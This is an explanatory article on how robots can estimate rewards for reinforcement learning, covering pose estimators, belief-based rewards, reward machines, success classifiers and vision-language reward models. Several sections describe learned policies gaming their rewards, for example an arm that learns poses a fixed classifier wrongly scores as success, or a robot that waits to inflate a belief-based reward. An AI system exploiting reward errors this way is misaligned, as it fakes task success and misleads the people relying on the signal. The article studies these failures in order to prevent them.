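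Results were much better on a USB connector, where the researchers counted how often the estimated pose was accurate enough for their insertion controller. SAM-6D succeeded in 3 of 50 trials, and the older approach of aligning an accurate stored model succeeded in 43 of 50. The team's method, which needed no stored model, succeeded in 42 of 50 trials when it built a new model each time, and in all 20 trials when it reused a model it had already checked. A factory that has the CAD file may therefore gain little from the newer method.

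Touch can be more precise than vision, and the gripper does not block it. In *Accurate Pose Estimation Using Contact Manifold Sampling for Safe Peg-in-Hole Insertion* (2025), a robot estimates the pose of a partly inserted peg from contact. The average position error across five shapes was about 0.33 mm. Lengthening the observation from 6 to 10 seconds cut the orientation error from 0.85 to 0.60 degrees but did not change the position error. Insertion success depended mostly on orientation, so checking only the position error would have missed the main cause of failure.

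Accuracy on one connector is a poor predictor of accuracy on another. *Touch2Insert* (2026) compared its touch-based estimator in simulation with a method that matches features between images of the peg and the hole. The matching method's error was below a millimeter on an audio jack but much larger on two other connectors. On the Lightning connector, it often matched points that did not correspond.

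### Predicting the reward without estimating a pose

A network can also learn to go straight from images to the reward. The one in *Rewarding DINO* receives two camera images and a written goal, and outputs a single score. Its training data came from 24 simulated tasks, where the simulator had computed the reward at each of about 169,000 steps. The researchers did not train the network to reproduce those values. They gave it pairs of observations from the same task and penalized it for ranking them in the wrong order:

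loss = log(1 + exp(−y (s₀ − s₁) / τ))

Here s₀ and s₁ are the two scores, and y is 1 if the first observation had the higher true reward and −1 if it had the lower. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss responds to a mistake. Ranking is enough for many purposes, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best.

On new simulated data, the network ranked over 80% of pairs correctly when their rewards differed by 6% to 70% of the task's range. Accuracy fell for larger differences, which should be easier to rank. The paper attributes this to states that look alike but have very different rewards, such as those just before and just after an object slips from the gripper.

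The researchers then trained policies on eight of the tasks, using the score to supplement a binary success signal from the simulator. Policies solved most of the tasks with either this combination or the simulator's own dense reward, but not with the success signal alone. No policy solved the assembly task. On a real robot, the researchers could only check by eye whether the scores looked reasonable, because they had no true reward to compare them with. The network was not trained to detect success, so training a policy on a real robot would still require a success signal from another source.

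Predicting the reward directly saves an engineer from building a pose estimator and writing a formula, but it makes errors harder to diagnose. This is because an engineer can check an estimated plug depth with a ruler but has no similar way to check a predicted reward of 3.7.

### A 2 mm tolerance and a 3 mm error

Suppose the plug must be within 2 mm of the correct depth, and the estimator's error follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 mm. The reward is 1 if the estimated depth is within tolerance. For a plug that is really x mm short of the correct depth, the chance of acceptance is

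P(accept) = Φ((2 − x)/3) − Φ((−2 − x)/3)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A perfectly inserted plug passes about 50% of the time, and a plug 5 mm short passes about 15% of the time.

A robot could still learn from this noisy reward with one reading per execution, because the chance of acceptance is highest at the correct depth.

Many training programs, however, check for success at every step and end the episode the first time the check passes. If the robot leaves the plug 5 mm short and the program takes 20 independent readings, the chance that at least one passes is

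1 − (1 − 0.149)²⁰ ≈ 0.96

The robot now gets almost the same reward for missing by 5 mm as for seating the plug. Averaging the 20 readings before applying the test fixes this by reducing the standard deviation to 3/√20, or about 0.67 mm. A seated plug then passes 99.7% of the time, and a 5 mm miss almost never passes.

A constant bias has a different effect. Suppose the estimator also reports every plug as 4 mm deeper than it is. A plug that is 5 mm short then appears only 1 mm short, and a perfectly seated plug appears 4 mm too deep.

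| Test | Seated, no bias | 5 mm short, no bias | Seated, 4 mm bias | 5 mm short, 4 mm bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 50% | 15% | 23% | 47% |
| Any of 20 readings | nearly 100% | 96% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| Average of 20 readings | 99.7% | under 0.001% | 0.1% | 93% |

With the bias, averaging makes the reward worse because it removes the random error but not the bias. The test is now most likely to accept a plug that is 4 mm short of fully seated, and a learning algorithm will train the robot to stop there. A one-sided test, which accepts any plug that seems deep enough, would also accept the seated plug, but it would still accept one that is 5 mm short.

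Biases like this are common. A robot with a wrist camera needs to know exactly how the camera is mounted, and Tang and colleagues list leftover errors in that calibration among the errors their method must tolerate. *Text-Guided 6D Object Pose Rearrangement via Closed-Loop VLM Agents* (2026) shows a case where errors in depth estimated from an ordinary image shifted an object's apparent height, so the robot grasped it in the wrong place.

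Between purely random error and constant bias lie correlated errors, which are similar from one reading to the next. If the correlation between any two readings is ρ, the average of n readings has the variance

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With σ = 3 mm and ρ = 0.8, averaging 20 readings reduces the standard deviation only from 3 mm to 2.7 mm. Twenty frames from a fixed camera pointed at a motionless plug may give little more information than one, because the lighting, reflections and blocked view are the same in all of them.

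New information has to come from a reading with different errors, such as one from another viewpoint or another sensor. *ActivePose* (2025) moves the camera to resolve ambiguous views and to keep the object visible during an insertion. In its tests, the robot completed 40% of 20 insertions with a fixed camera, often failing because the socket was outside the picture. A camera-guided method that estimated the pose only once, at the start, completed 50%, failing partly because it lost track of the pose on the way.

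### Using the whole belief as the reward

The threshold test discards information, since an estimate barely inside the tolerance earns as much as one in the center. An alternative is to base the reward on the whole belief b, where b(s) is the probability of state s. The expected reward under the belief is

R̄(b) = Σ b(s) R(s)

summed over all states. If the true reward is 1 for a seated plug and 0 otherwise, this is simply the probability that the plug is seated.

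If the belief is correct and uses the full history of observations and actions, replacing the true reward with R̄ leaves the expected return of every policy unchanged. To see why, let h_t be the history up to step t, and let b_t be the correct probabilities given that history. Then R̄(b_t) is the average true reward over all executions with that history. Averaging again over all histories gives the overall average:

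E[ R̄(b_t) ] = E[ E[ R(s_t) | h_t ] ] = E[ R(s_t) ]

This holds at every step, so it also holds for the discounted sum. If the reward depends on an action and the state after it, the history must include the observation that follows the action. An individual execution may get too much or too little reward, but no policy can gain from these errors on average.

The argument requires that the program computing the reward have all the information the policy has. If the policy receives force measurements from the wrist and the reward program does not, the policy could stop pushing whenever the force showed that the plug was on the rim, and the program would still assign the usual probability of success. If both have the same history, the policy cannot single out the executions in which the belief is too high. This is also why some researchers consider belief-based rewards a defense against tampering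 with sensors.

Rounding the belief to yes or no removes the guarantee. Suppose policy C always ends with a 60% chance that the plug is seated, while policy D ends with a 95% chance in four-fifths of its executions and a 5% chance in the rest. D is better, with a true success rate of 77% against 60%. But if the program counts any chance above 50% as a success, C scores 1.0 and D scores 0.8.

A correct belief is hard to get in practice. Calculating one exactly requires a model of how the world responds to actions and how the sensors respond to the world. Nobody has such a model for contact between a plug, a latch and a flexible cable. Engineers can train a network on histories to approximate the belief, but the guarantee then holds only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

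### Why a score from a single frame can go wrong

A network can be trained to output the probability of success given the current image. Its scores are calibrated if, among all images scored 0.86, 86% show a success. Training such a network is not enough, because calibration depends on which states the robot visits.

Take the camera that can't distinguish a seated plug from one resting straight on the rim. Suppose an early policy seats the plug in 60% of its executions, leaves it on the rim in 10%, and jams it at a visible angle in 30%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the plug is seated when it looks seated is

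P(seated | looks seated) = (1 × 0.6) / (1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.3) ≈ 0.86

A network trained on these executions would correctly learn to score that image 0.86 and an image of a visibly crooked plug 0. Its average score would be 0.6, the true success rate.

The same network ranks the two policies from the earlier plug example in the wrong order, even though it was perfectly calibrated on its training data. Policy A seats the plug in 80% of its executions and visibly jams it in the rest, so its average score is 0.8 × 0.86, or about 0.69. Policy B always rests the plug on the rim and never succeeds, but it scores 0.86. Retraining the network only on B's executions would reduce the 0.86 score to 0, and A would then get no credit for its successes.

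A belief based on the history can avoid this. The image is the same, but B's history shows that the gripper stopped several millimeters too high and never pushed down, so a correct belief would give a low chance of success.

This also limits what a calibration test can establish. After adjustment, the probabilities from *Rewarding DINO* were off by an average of 4.3 percentage points with one method and 0.1 with another. These errors come from held-out data with the same mixture of expert and random behavior as the data used for the adjustment, but a policy trained on the scores may visit a different mixture of states.

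### Reward machines with unreliable labels

Many tasks have several steps, and the reward depends on which ones the robot has completed. For example, a technician might want a robot to seat the plug, hear the latch, and then tug the cable. A robot holding the cable at the end could have done all three steps or only the last.

A reward machine, which is a small flowchart, keeps track of this. Its boxes stand for stages of the task, and its arrows are labeled with events, such as "plug seated", and with the reward for following each arrow. At each step, a labeling function determines from the true state which events have occurred, but a real robot has to rely on a detector that is sometimes wrong.

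Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, studied how a robot should track its stage with such a detector. They prove that the problem is equivalent to a POMDP whose state is the state of the world combined with the current stage of the machine. They then compare three methods for estimating the stage:

- The naive method accepts the detector's best guess about each event and moves through the flowchart accordingly. It has no way to represent doubt, and one mistake carries over to all later steps.
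- Independent belief updating keeps a probability for each stage and updates it at every step, treating each output of the detector as new evidence.
- Temporal dependency modeling trains a model to predict the probability of each stage from the entire history, so it can learn that repeated outputs may share the same error.

Their example of a mining robot shows how independent updating fails. The robot must dig up gold and carry it to a depot, but it cannot reliably distinguish gold from worthless iron pyrite. Suppose it digs in a cell that it believes has a 30% chance of containing gold. After one dig, the belief that it has gold is 0.3. If it digs there again, the update treats this as another independent 30% chance:

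b_k = b_{k−1} + 0.3 (1 − b_{k−1}) = 1 − 0.7^k

The belief rises to 0.51 after two digs and 0.97 after ten. The correct value stays at 0.3, because the cell either contains gold or does not, and digging there again reveals nothing new.

Li and colleagues trained policies that received these beliefs as input. Each method led to different behavior:

| Task | Naive | Independent updating | Temporal dependency modeling |
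|---|---|---|---|
| Find gold and deliver it | Digs up pyrite from a cell rated 60% likely to be gold, then leaves | Digs repeatedly in the same cell | Digs in several cells |
| Fetch a package without running a red light | Reverses through the intersection, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Make sure a kitchen is clean, then leave | Enters and does the chores | Wanders around outside | Enters and does the chores |

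The robot at the traffic light has only a forward-facing camera, so it can't see the light when it reverses. The light is red less than half the time, so the naive method runs into the rounding problem again and treats the light as not red on every crossing. In the kitchen task, each chore has a one-third chance of being done already. Independent updating applies that chance again at every step, so after ten steps outside the door it gives each chore a 98% chance of being done.

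In every task, temporal dependency modeling performed about as well as a policy given the true labels. Recurrent policies, which have a memory but no information about the structure of the task, made little progress. The naive and independent methods did well in some tasks, including one where a simulated car had to touch a pillar of a named color. In that task, the detectors were least certain when the car was near the distance that counted as touching, and the car learned to drive closer. A policy can sometimes reduce errors in an estimate by avoiding the states where they occur.

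All of these policies used the true rewards during training but not afterward. The researchers also used true labels from 2,000 episodes per task to train the detectors and the history-based model, except in the gold task, where they set the probabilities by hand. A simulator supplied the true rewards and labels, which on a real robot would have to come from an instrumented workspace or a person. Temporal dependency modeling also needs a new model for each reward machine, and Li and colleagues warn that some stages may occur too rarely to provide enough training data. The other two methods can use a general-purpose detector. In the traffic task, the vision-language model GPT-4o was nearly as good as a detector trained on true labels.

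### When the belief also determines the reward

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, go further with a method called Prob-IRM. It learns the reward machine itself from unreliable labels and computes the policy's reward from the belief about the current stage. With a true reward of 1 for success and −1 for a failure that the robot can't undo, the reward at each step is

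r_t = [b_{t+1}(success) − b_t(success)] − [b_{t+1}(failure) − b_t(failure)]

Without discounting, these changes add up to the final belief in success minus the final belief in failure. (The method also adds a shaping reward for probable progress through the machine.)

The researchers illustrate the belief with a robot that must fetch coffee in an office of 108 cells, two of which have coffee machines. Its coffee sensor is right 99% of the time. If the sensor detects coffee, Bayes' rule gives

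(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

The probability is this low because a false alarm could occur in any of the many cells without coffee. The calculation assumes that the robot is equally likely to be in any cell, which stops being true once it learns where to go. For a robot that spends half its steps at a coffee machine, the same reading would mean a 99% chance of coffee.

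Prob-IRM uses independent updating, so it can make the same mistake as the mining robot. If the coffee robot stays where it is and gets the same reading twice more, the belief rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96. The mistake is more serious when the belief determines the reward. For example, a latch detector might give a 30% chance of a closed latch in every frame of a motionless plug. If closing the latch is the last stage, the robot can raise its total reward from 0.3 to 0.97 by waiting ten frames.

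Parac and colleagues acknowledge the problem but report that it had little effect in their experiments. With one unreliable type of sensor, Prob-IRM solved nearly all of their simulated tasks about as well as a method that started with a correct, hand-written reward machine. Even when the sensors were right only 80% of the time, Prob-IRM had trouble with just one of the main tasks, visiting four places in order. A method that ignored sensor errors did much worse when there were any.

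Two further tests were less reassuring. In the first, the researchers made every relevant sensor unreliable. Small false beliefs in success accumulated at each step and could end an episode early, as in the plug example with 20 readings. This affected the hand-written machine more than the one Prob-IRM had learned. In the second, the researchers replaced the simulated sensor errors with those of trained classifiers, and neither method reached its best performance. The classifiers' errors are probably closer to those of a camera on a real robot, which tend to recur in the same situations.

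Prob-IRM does not need true labels for individual events, but it assumes that the robot knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded. The paper suggests that a human supervisor could provide this information. For the plug, the supervisor might be a technician who tugs the cable after every attempt.

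## Learning a success classifier from example images

A success classifier is a network trained on labeled images to recognize the finished task in new ones. It takes an observation and outputs the probability that the task is complete, which the robot uses as its reward. Labeling some images once is less work than having a technician tug a cable after each of several hundred training attempts, and this method doesn't require anyone to estimate a pose or write a formula for success.

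### From labeled pictures to a reward

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe a procedure that needs about five minutes of data collection per task. Their system, HIL-SERL, trains robot arms in the real world while a person watches and takes over the controls when necessary. They make each classifier as follows:

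1. Choose cameras that show the result, starting with those on the wrist and adding side cameras if needed. Crop the images to the relevant area and shrink them to 128 × 128 pixels.
2. Steer the robot through the task about ten times, pressing a button when the task is complete. This gives about 200 success images and 1,000 failure images.
3. Train a small network on top of one that has already learned to process ordinary photographs. For an image with label y (1 for success, 0 for failure) and output p, the loss is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].
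4. Test the classifier on other images. If it makes mistakes, record more examples of the situations that confuse it and retrain.
5. Give the robot a reward of 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise.

The 200 success images show only about ten successes, with some 20 similar frames of each, so they vary less than images of 200 separate successes would. Recording ten more attempts would probably help more than saving extra frames from the same ten.

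The choice of negatives, or failure images, matters even more. If the gripper is open in every success image and closed in every failure image, the network can classify them all correctly from the gripper alone. Useful negatives for the plug task would show a plug on the socket's rim, a plug halfway in, a crooked plug, and an empty socket with the gripper open beside it.

There are other ways to turn the output into a reward. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, the predecessor of HIL-SERL, use

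r = log p(success | image)

The logarithm magnifies differences between small probabilities. When p rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the reward rises by 2.3, which can guide a robot that is still far from finishing. But log p is never positive, so if dropping the plug ends the execution, a robot can get a higher total reward by dropping it early.

The logarithm can also favor the wrong policy, even with correct probabilities. Take the earlier policies C, with a constant 60% chance of success, and D, with a 95% chance four times out of five and a 5% chance otherwise. D is better, but their average final rewards are

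C: log 0.6 ≈ −0.51
D: 0.8 log 0.95 + 0.2 log 0.05 ≈ −0.64

so a robot trained on log p would prefer C. Using p itself avoids this but gives less guidance at the start.

### Why a fixed classifier fails

*End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes a robot that was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker. Instead, it learned to move its arm in a way that made the classifier output a success probability of 1.0 while the object was nowhere near the marker. The training images had not included that arm position. Singh writes that preventing this with a fixed classifier would require negative examples covering every part of the space the robot could reach.

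High accuracy on test images does little to prevent a robot from learning to exploit a classifier's mistakes. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts one unfamiliar image in a thousand, and the robot sees 25,000 images during training. The robot will encounter about 25 false successes. The learning algorithm will then make the actions that led to them more likely, and soon the robot will produce such images all the time.

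Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, tested fixed success classifiers as rewards in simulation. They trained the classifiers on examples of success and on states visited by a robot moving at random, which seldom comes close to finishing a task. In one test, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal 3 meters away. With the fixed classifier, it ended up 2.7 to 3.9 meters from the goal on average, depending on how the researchers combined the rewards from different steps. With their proposed method, it ended up about 0.6 meters away.

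### Using the robot's own images as negatives

The VICE method retrains the classifier while the robot learns. The user supplies only examples of success. The program runs the current policy, trains the classifier to distinguish the user's examples from images the policy has just produced, updates the policy with the new reward, and repeats. If the robot finds an odd arm position that the classifier accepts, the next round of training uses images of that position as negative examples, which lowers their score.

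In the original version, the classifier judges a state s together with an action a, and has the form

D(s, a) = p_θ(s, a) / (p_θ(s, a) + π(a | s))

The program can already compute π(a | s), the policy's probability of choosing the action, so training only has to fit p_θ. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), which equals log p_θ − log π. The −log π term encourages the robot to keep varying its actions. Later versions simplified this so that users could supply images without actions.

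An obvious objection is that a robot that is learning well will produce real successes, and VICE labels those as failures too. To see what happens, let q(x) be the frequency of image x among the user's examples and m(x) its frequency among the robot's images. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of both, its best possible output is

D(x) = q(x) / (q(x) + m(x))

A visible failure never appears among the user's examples, so its score is 0. Now suppose that a share u of the robot's images show successes, with the same variety as the user's examples. For those images m = uq, and the score is

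D = 1 / (1 + u)

This is near 1 when successes are rare, 0.83 when they make up a fifth of the images, and 0.5 when every image is a success. The score is no longer a probability of success, but successes still score higher than failures. Lecture slides from Stanford's *Learning Rewards* give the same lower limit of 0.5 and stress that the training batches must be balanced. With ten of the robot's images for every example from the user, the limit would be 1/11, or about 0.09.

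The limit also depends on the robot's successes being as varied as the examples. Suppose a robot must put a book in either of two empty slots, and the user's pictures show the book in the left slot half the time and in the right slot half the time. If the robot always uses the left slot and all its images show the book there, that slot scores 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one-third, while the unused slot would score 1. This gives the robot an incentive to use both slots, although the task requires only one.

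VICE offers less protection in the plug task because it can eliminate only false positives that look different from real successes. If a plug on the rim looks exactly like a seated plug, a policy that always leaves it there produces images that match the user's examples. The score for these images never falls below 0.5, while a visibly jammed plug scores 0.

### Asking a person about the highest-scoring image

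VICE originally needed many examples of success, including 10,000 images for a simulated pushing task. Singh and colleagues started with 80 per task and had a person occasionally label an image the robot had seen as a success or a failure. At regular intervals, the program selected the image with the highest score since the last label for labeling.

It is more usual to ask the person about the image the classifier is least sure about. The researchers found that this worked poorly because they needed to find false positives, which by definition have high scores, rather than make the classifier accurate everywhere. Images the person confirmed as successes were added to the examples, while rejected images required no change because VICE was already using them as negatives.

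They tested the combination on a real robot arm that saw only 84 × 84 pixel color images. The success rates come from ten trials per task:

| Task | Training time | Questions | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | VICE and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 1.5 hours | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 4 hours | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
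| Put a book in an empty slot | 3 hours | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

Ten trials are too few to measure a success rate precisely, but the fixed classifier's failure on all three tasks is hard to attribute to chance. The person answered questions about fewer than one in 200 of the robot's steps.

The cloth task also shows why a learned reward can be worth the effort. When the researchers instead rewarded the robot for bringing its gripper to the right position, the robot moved the gripper there in a straight line and failed to drape the cloth.

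### Leaving the robot to train alone

Zhu and colleagues wanted to remove the person from training altogether. They collected 200 success images per task, which took less than an hour, then left a three-fingered robot hand to practice turning a valve and sliding four beads along a rod. Nobody answered questions or put the objects back between attempts.

VICE alone failed from most starting positions. In simulated tests, a robot without resets tended to stay near the goal once it got there, so it learned little about reaching the goal from elsewhere. With VICE, staying near the goal also fills the classifier's negative examples with successes, which pushes the score for success down toward 0.5. The remedy was to alternate between two policies. One was trained to complete the task, and the other was rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states, which disturbed the objects and gave the first policy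 a new starting position.

The resulting policies worked from nearly all starting positions after about 5 hours of training on one task and 17 on the other, though the paper is inconsistent about which task took longer. The researchers could judge performance only after training, because the valve and beads had no sensors.

These experiments from 2018 to 2020 showed that robots could learn from example images, but the classifiers often provided little guidance on long tasks. If every image the robot collects is labeled as a failure, a network can learn to output nearly 0 for all of them, so the robot cannot tell whether it is getting closer to success. To make the scores change more gradually, Singh and colleagues blended pairs of training images and blended their labels in the same proportions. In simulation, this helped with opening a door and picking up a ball but slightly worsened performance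 on pushing.

Gradual scores can also mislead. Robohub's *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* (2021) describes a maze with the goal just behind a wall. A smoothed classifier gives a high score to the near side of the wall because it is close to the goal in a straight line, and the robot gets stuck there. The proposed remedy, MURAL, fits the classifier twice for each image it scores, once with the image labeled a success and once with it labeled a failure. If both labels are easy to fit, the image is unfamiliar and gets a score near 0.5, which encourages the robot to explore. Doing this exactly would take over a month for a single training run, so the researchers trained a network to approximate it about 400 times faster.

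### Rewards from a picture of the goal

A user could instead provide a single picture of the desired result, and the robot then needs a rule for deciding whether its current image matches. Many methods compress both images with a network and reward similarity, but the robot may find images that the network wrongly rates as similar to the goal. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (Lin, Baweja and Held, 2019) uses the strictest possible rule, an indicator reward, which is positive only if the current image is identical to the goal image and negative otherwise.

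Two camera images are almost never identical, so a robot rewarded only for an exact match would normally never receive a positive reward. Lin and colleagues get around this by changing the goals after the fact. Their policy takes a goal image as an input. When the program reuses a stored step for training, it replaces the original goal 45% of the time with the image the robot actually obtained, which makes the reward positive by definition. It uses a later image from the same execution another 45% of the time and keeps the original goal 10% of the time. The robot learns to reach many different images, eventually including the one the user wants.

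The rule misses many successes. A rope one millimeter from its target position counts as a failure even if the user would accept it. To reduce such errors, the program discards a step labeled as a failure when the critic's prediction is so high that the robot has probably reached the goal. The researchers also prove a limit on how many extra steps the remaining errors can add. If the fastest route to any acceptable result takes t₁ steps, and moving between any two acceptable results takes at most d steps, the best policy under the indicator reward needs at most t₁ + d steps.

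Lin and colleagues accept missed successes because false positives did more harm in their tests. They trained a simulated arm to reach a position and randomly flipped some of its rewards. The arm still learned when a large share of its successes were marked as failures, but its performance dropped sharply as more failures were marked as successes. Although random flips at a constant rate do not change which policy is best, as the earlier formula showed, most steps in early training are failures, so false positives corrupt many more rewards than missed successes do.

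In a simulated rope task, the indicator reward performed nearly as well as a reward based on the true state, while three methods based on learned similarity did not reach reasonable accuracy. The only test on a real robot was much easier, requiring the gripper to come within 10 cm of a target.

The claim that the indicator reward has no false positives also depends on each image corresponding to only one state. If the gripper covers the socket in a goal image, that image can correspond to more than one state, so even an exact match can be a false positive.

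### Fixed classifiers that worked

SERL supports both fixed classifiers and VICE. With classifier rewards, it took 31 minutes to learn to route a cable into a clip, and 105 minutes to learn two policies, one that moved an object to another bin and one that moved it back, so that nobody had to reset the task. Every policy succeeded in all 100 test trials. For inserting a component into a circuit board, the researchers computed the reward from the gripper's position, assuming the component would not slip.

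HIL-SERL extended the approach to harder tasks, with a separate classifier for nearly every one. Each of the policies below succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials:

| Task | Classifier's cameras | Classifier accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | Two on the wrist | 97% | 1.5 hours |
| Install a solid-state drive | Two on the wrist, one at the side | 95% | 1 hour |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | One at the side | 96% | 2.5 hours |
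| Fit a timing belt with two arms | Two at the side | 96% | 6 hours |
| Pass an object between two arms | One at the side | 99% | 2.5 hours |

One task had no classifier. When the robot used a whip to knock a block out of a Jenga tower, a person labeled the result of each attempt.

An accuracy of 97% does not show how many of the errors are false positives. Even a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each failure image can add up over 100 steps, as the errors did with the repeated depth readings. Anyone using the method should therefore measure false positives separately and over whole executions.

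HIL-SERL's fixed classifiers worked well, even though Singh and colleagues' fixed classifier failed on every task. One likely reason is that people chose better negative examples and added examples of mistakes. Another is that the robot started with 20 to 30 demonstrations and usually received live corrections, which kept it close to situations in the classifier's training data. On three tasks, training without demonstrations or corrections never produced a success. But the comparisons varied the demonstrations and corrections, not the classifier, so they do not show how much demonstrations and corrections reduced reward hacking.

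Luo and colleagues also have some evidence that does not depend on the classifiers. The computer started up after the robot installed the memory card, drive and USB cable in sequence.

### Conditions that the image does not show

The HIL-SERL researchers counted a fully inserted memory card as a success even if it was not locked, so starting the computer did not test the lock. This criterion made the task easier to reset. They suggest pressing the card down afterward if the user wants it locked.

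Suppose a user wants the latch closed, but an open latch looks the same as a closed one. If half of the plugs that look seated are unlatched, an image classifier can do no better than output 0.5 for all of them. Neither more images nor a larger network will help. The classifier may appear to do better by using a clue such as the gripper's height, but that clue can stop working as soon as the policy's movements change.

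If a condition is merely out of view, another camera or a better moment to take the picture may solve the problem. HIL-SERL's USB task counts as complete only after the robot has released the plug, and its classifier uses a side camera. A wrist camera can give a closer view of a small gap, but it moves with the gripper, whose fingers may still block the view.

Force readings can provide evidence that camera images don't. HIL-SERL gave wrist force and torque to most of its policies, but its classifiers received only images. A policy can sometimes exploit the reward when it has information that the classifier lacks. A classifier for the latch could take the last second or so of force and joint-velocity readings as well as the image, so that it does not miss the click. Its negative examples should include hard pushes against the rim, or it may learn to treat any large force as a click.

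A test pull makes the hidden condition visible. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a latched plug stays in during 99% of pulls and an unlatched one during 5%. If half of the plugs were latched beforehand, the chance that one is latched after it survives a pull is

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.05) ≈ 0.95

The classifier could then compare images from before and after the pull. A fixed program should pull with the same force every time, because a policy that controls the pull could learn to pull gently. The negative examples should include plugs wedged in at an angle, which may also resist the pull.

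Whatever inputs the classifier uses, someone has to label its training examples using better evidence than the original image, because a person looking at the same image would also label the plug on the rim as a success. For the latch, the labels could come from a technician who inspects each plug by hand, or from one practice socket with a switch behind the latch.

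## General reward models that read video and instructions

A team that trains robots on fifty tasks would need fifty success classifiers, each with its own labeled images. Researchers have recently tried to replace these classifiers with one model that takes a video of the robot and a written instruction, such as "plug the cable into the socket", and outputs a score. Most of these reward models start from a vision-language model (VLM), a network already trained on huge numbers of images, videos and texts. A VLM answers a question about a picture by predicting text one small piece, or token, at a time. Researchers either train the VLM further on robot videos or get a score from it without further training.

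### What the score means

These models often output a single number, and the same number can mean different things for different models. In their survey, Liang, Lin and colleagues sort the models into five families by the question the output is used to answer. This table applies the families to a plug halfway into its socket, with made-up outputs.

| Family | Question | Possible output |
|---|---|---|
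| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | 2% chance that it is done |
| Absolute progress | How far along is it? | 0.8 of the way |
| Relative | Which of two situations is better? | This one is better than a plug on the bench |
| Temporal value | Which stage is this, how long will the rest take, or what return can the robot expect? | 2 seconds left |
| Hybrid | Several of these at once | 0.8 of the way, and not done |

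The differences matter most when something goes wrong. If the robot drops the plug just before reaching the socket, a progress score should fall sharply, but the expected return may hardly change if the policy is good at picking the plug up again.

### Grading a finished execution

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two models to grade the outcome of a robot's attempt at a task. Each model takes the instruction and a video of the whole attempt, and outputs a grade from 1 to 5. A 1 means no progress toward the goal, a 3 means good progress but a major requirement violated, a 4 means one minor requirement is missing, and a 5 means the final state meets every requirement. The robot receives its reward only at the end of the attempt.

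The team chose five progress levels after a test in simulation. They trained a VLM to predict success or failure, a continuous progress value, or one of five progress levels, and used each prediction as the reward on three tasks. Both progress rewards worked nearly as well as the simulator's true success signal, but the learned success-or-failure reward did much worse. This may be because mistaking a near miss for a success raises a five-level reward by only one level, but raises a success-or-failure reward from zero to its maximum. Five levels worked about as well as a continuous value and are easier for people to assign consistently.

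The larger model's grades were off by 0.67 on average across 2,831 test executions with human-checked labels, the smallest error among the 22 models compared. Under the rubric, a fully inserted plug with its latch open might deserve a 4, provided the video shows the latch.

### Reading progress out of a VLM without training it

Many VLMs with downloadable weights do badly when someone asks them for a completion percentage. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that the trouble lay in writing numbers rather than in understanding the video. Their program shows the VLM the video up to time t, together with a statement that the video completes the task, and reads off the probability that the next token is "True":

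r_t = log p("True" | video up to t, instruction)

On 150 successful executions, this score averaged −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with instructions from other tasks, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.19 and 0.006. The score therefore depends on the instruction and not only on the length of the video. An alternative version that scored the probability of the instruction's own words worked less well. The team's explanation is that if the instruction is to peel an apple, a video showing an apple makes the word "apple" likely whether or not the robot peels anything.

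The formula uses only past frames, so a robot could receive the score as a reward while it works. Chen and colleagues tested it on real robots in a gentler way, by imitation. They gave each step of a human demonstration the weight

w_t = min{ exp(0.2 (r_t − r_{t−1})), 2 }

so that steps that raised the score counted more. With 50 demonstrations for each of six tasks, ordinary imitation earned an average of 4.8 points out of 10, counting partial successes, and weighted imitation earned 6.8. The method needs no reward-model training, but it is sensitive to how the prompt is formatted. The team also warns that scores may be noisy for small objects and precise alignment, which is a fair description of the plug task.

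### Comparing two moments

A model can also look at two images and estimate how much the task advanced between them. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model called VLAC to do this. For a successful demonstration with T frames, the label for the change from frame i to frame j is

c = (j − i) / (T − i)

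which is the share of the remaining time that has passed. Going from frame 20 to frame 60 of 100 gives 40/80, or 0.5. Swapping the images gives a negative label. During reinforcement learning, the robot receives the predicted change as its reward at each step, and VLAC also answers a yes-or-no question about whether the task is done. (That second output makes it a hybrid in the survey.) To train the yes-or-no answer, the team labeled the first 80% of each demonstration as unfinished and the last 5% as finished. They left the frames in between unlabeled because they could not tell exactly when the task was complete.

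The team also set the label to zero for any two images that differed by less than 1%, so that standing still would not count as progress. A latch closing behind the gripper would probably change the image by less than 1%, so its label would also be zero.

As printed, the VLAC formula gives −8 for a step from frame 90 back to frame 10. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, keep the label between −1 and 1 by scaling gains and losses differently. If Φ is progress from 0 to 1, the change H is

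H = (Φ_after − Φ_before) / (1 − Φ_before) for a gain
H = (Φ_after − Φ_before) / Φ_before for a loss

A plug that moves from 0.8 to 0.9 has covered half the remaining distance, so H is 0.5. If it slips from 0.8 back to 0.4, H is −0.5.

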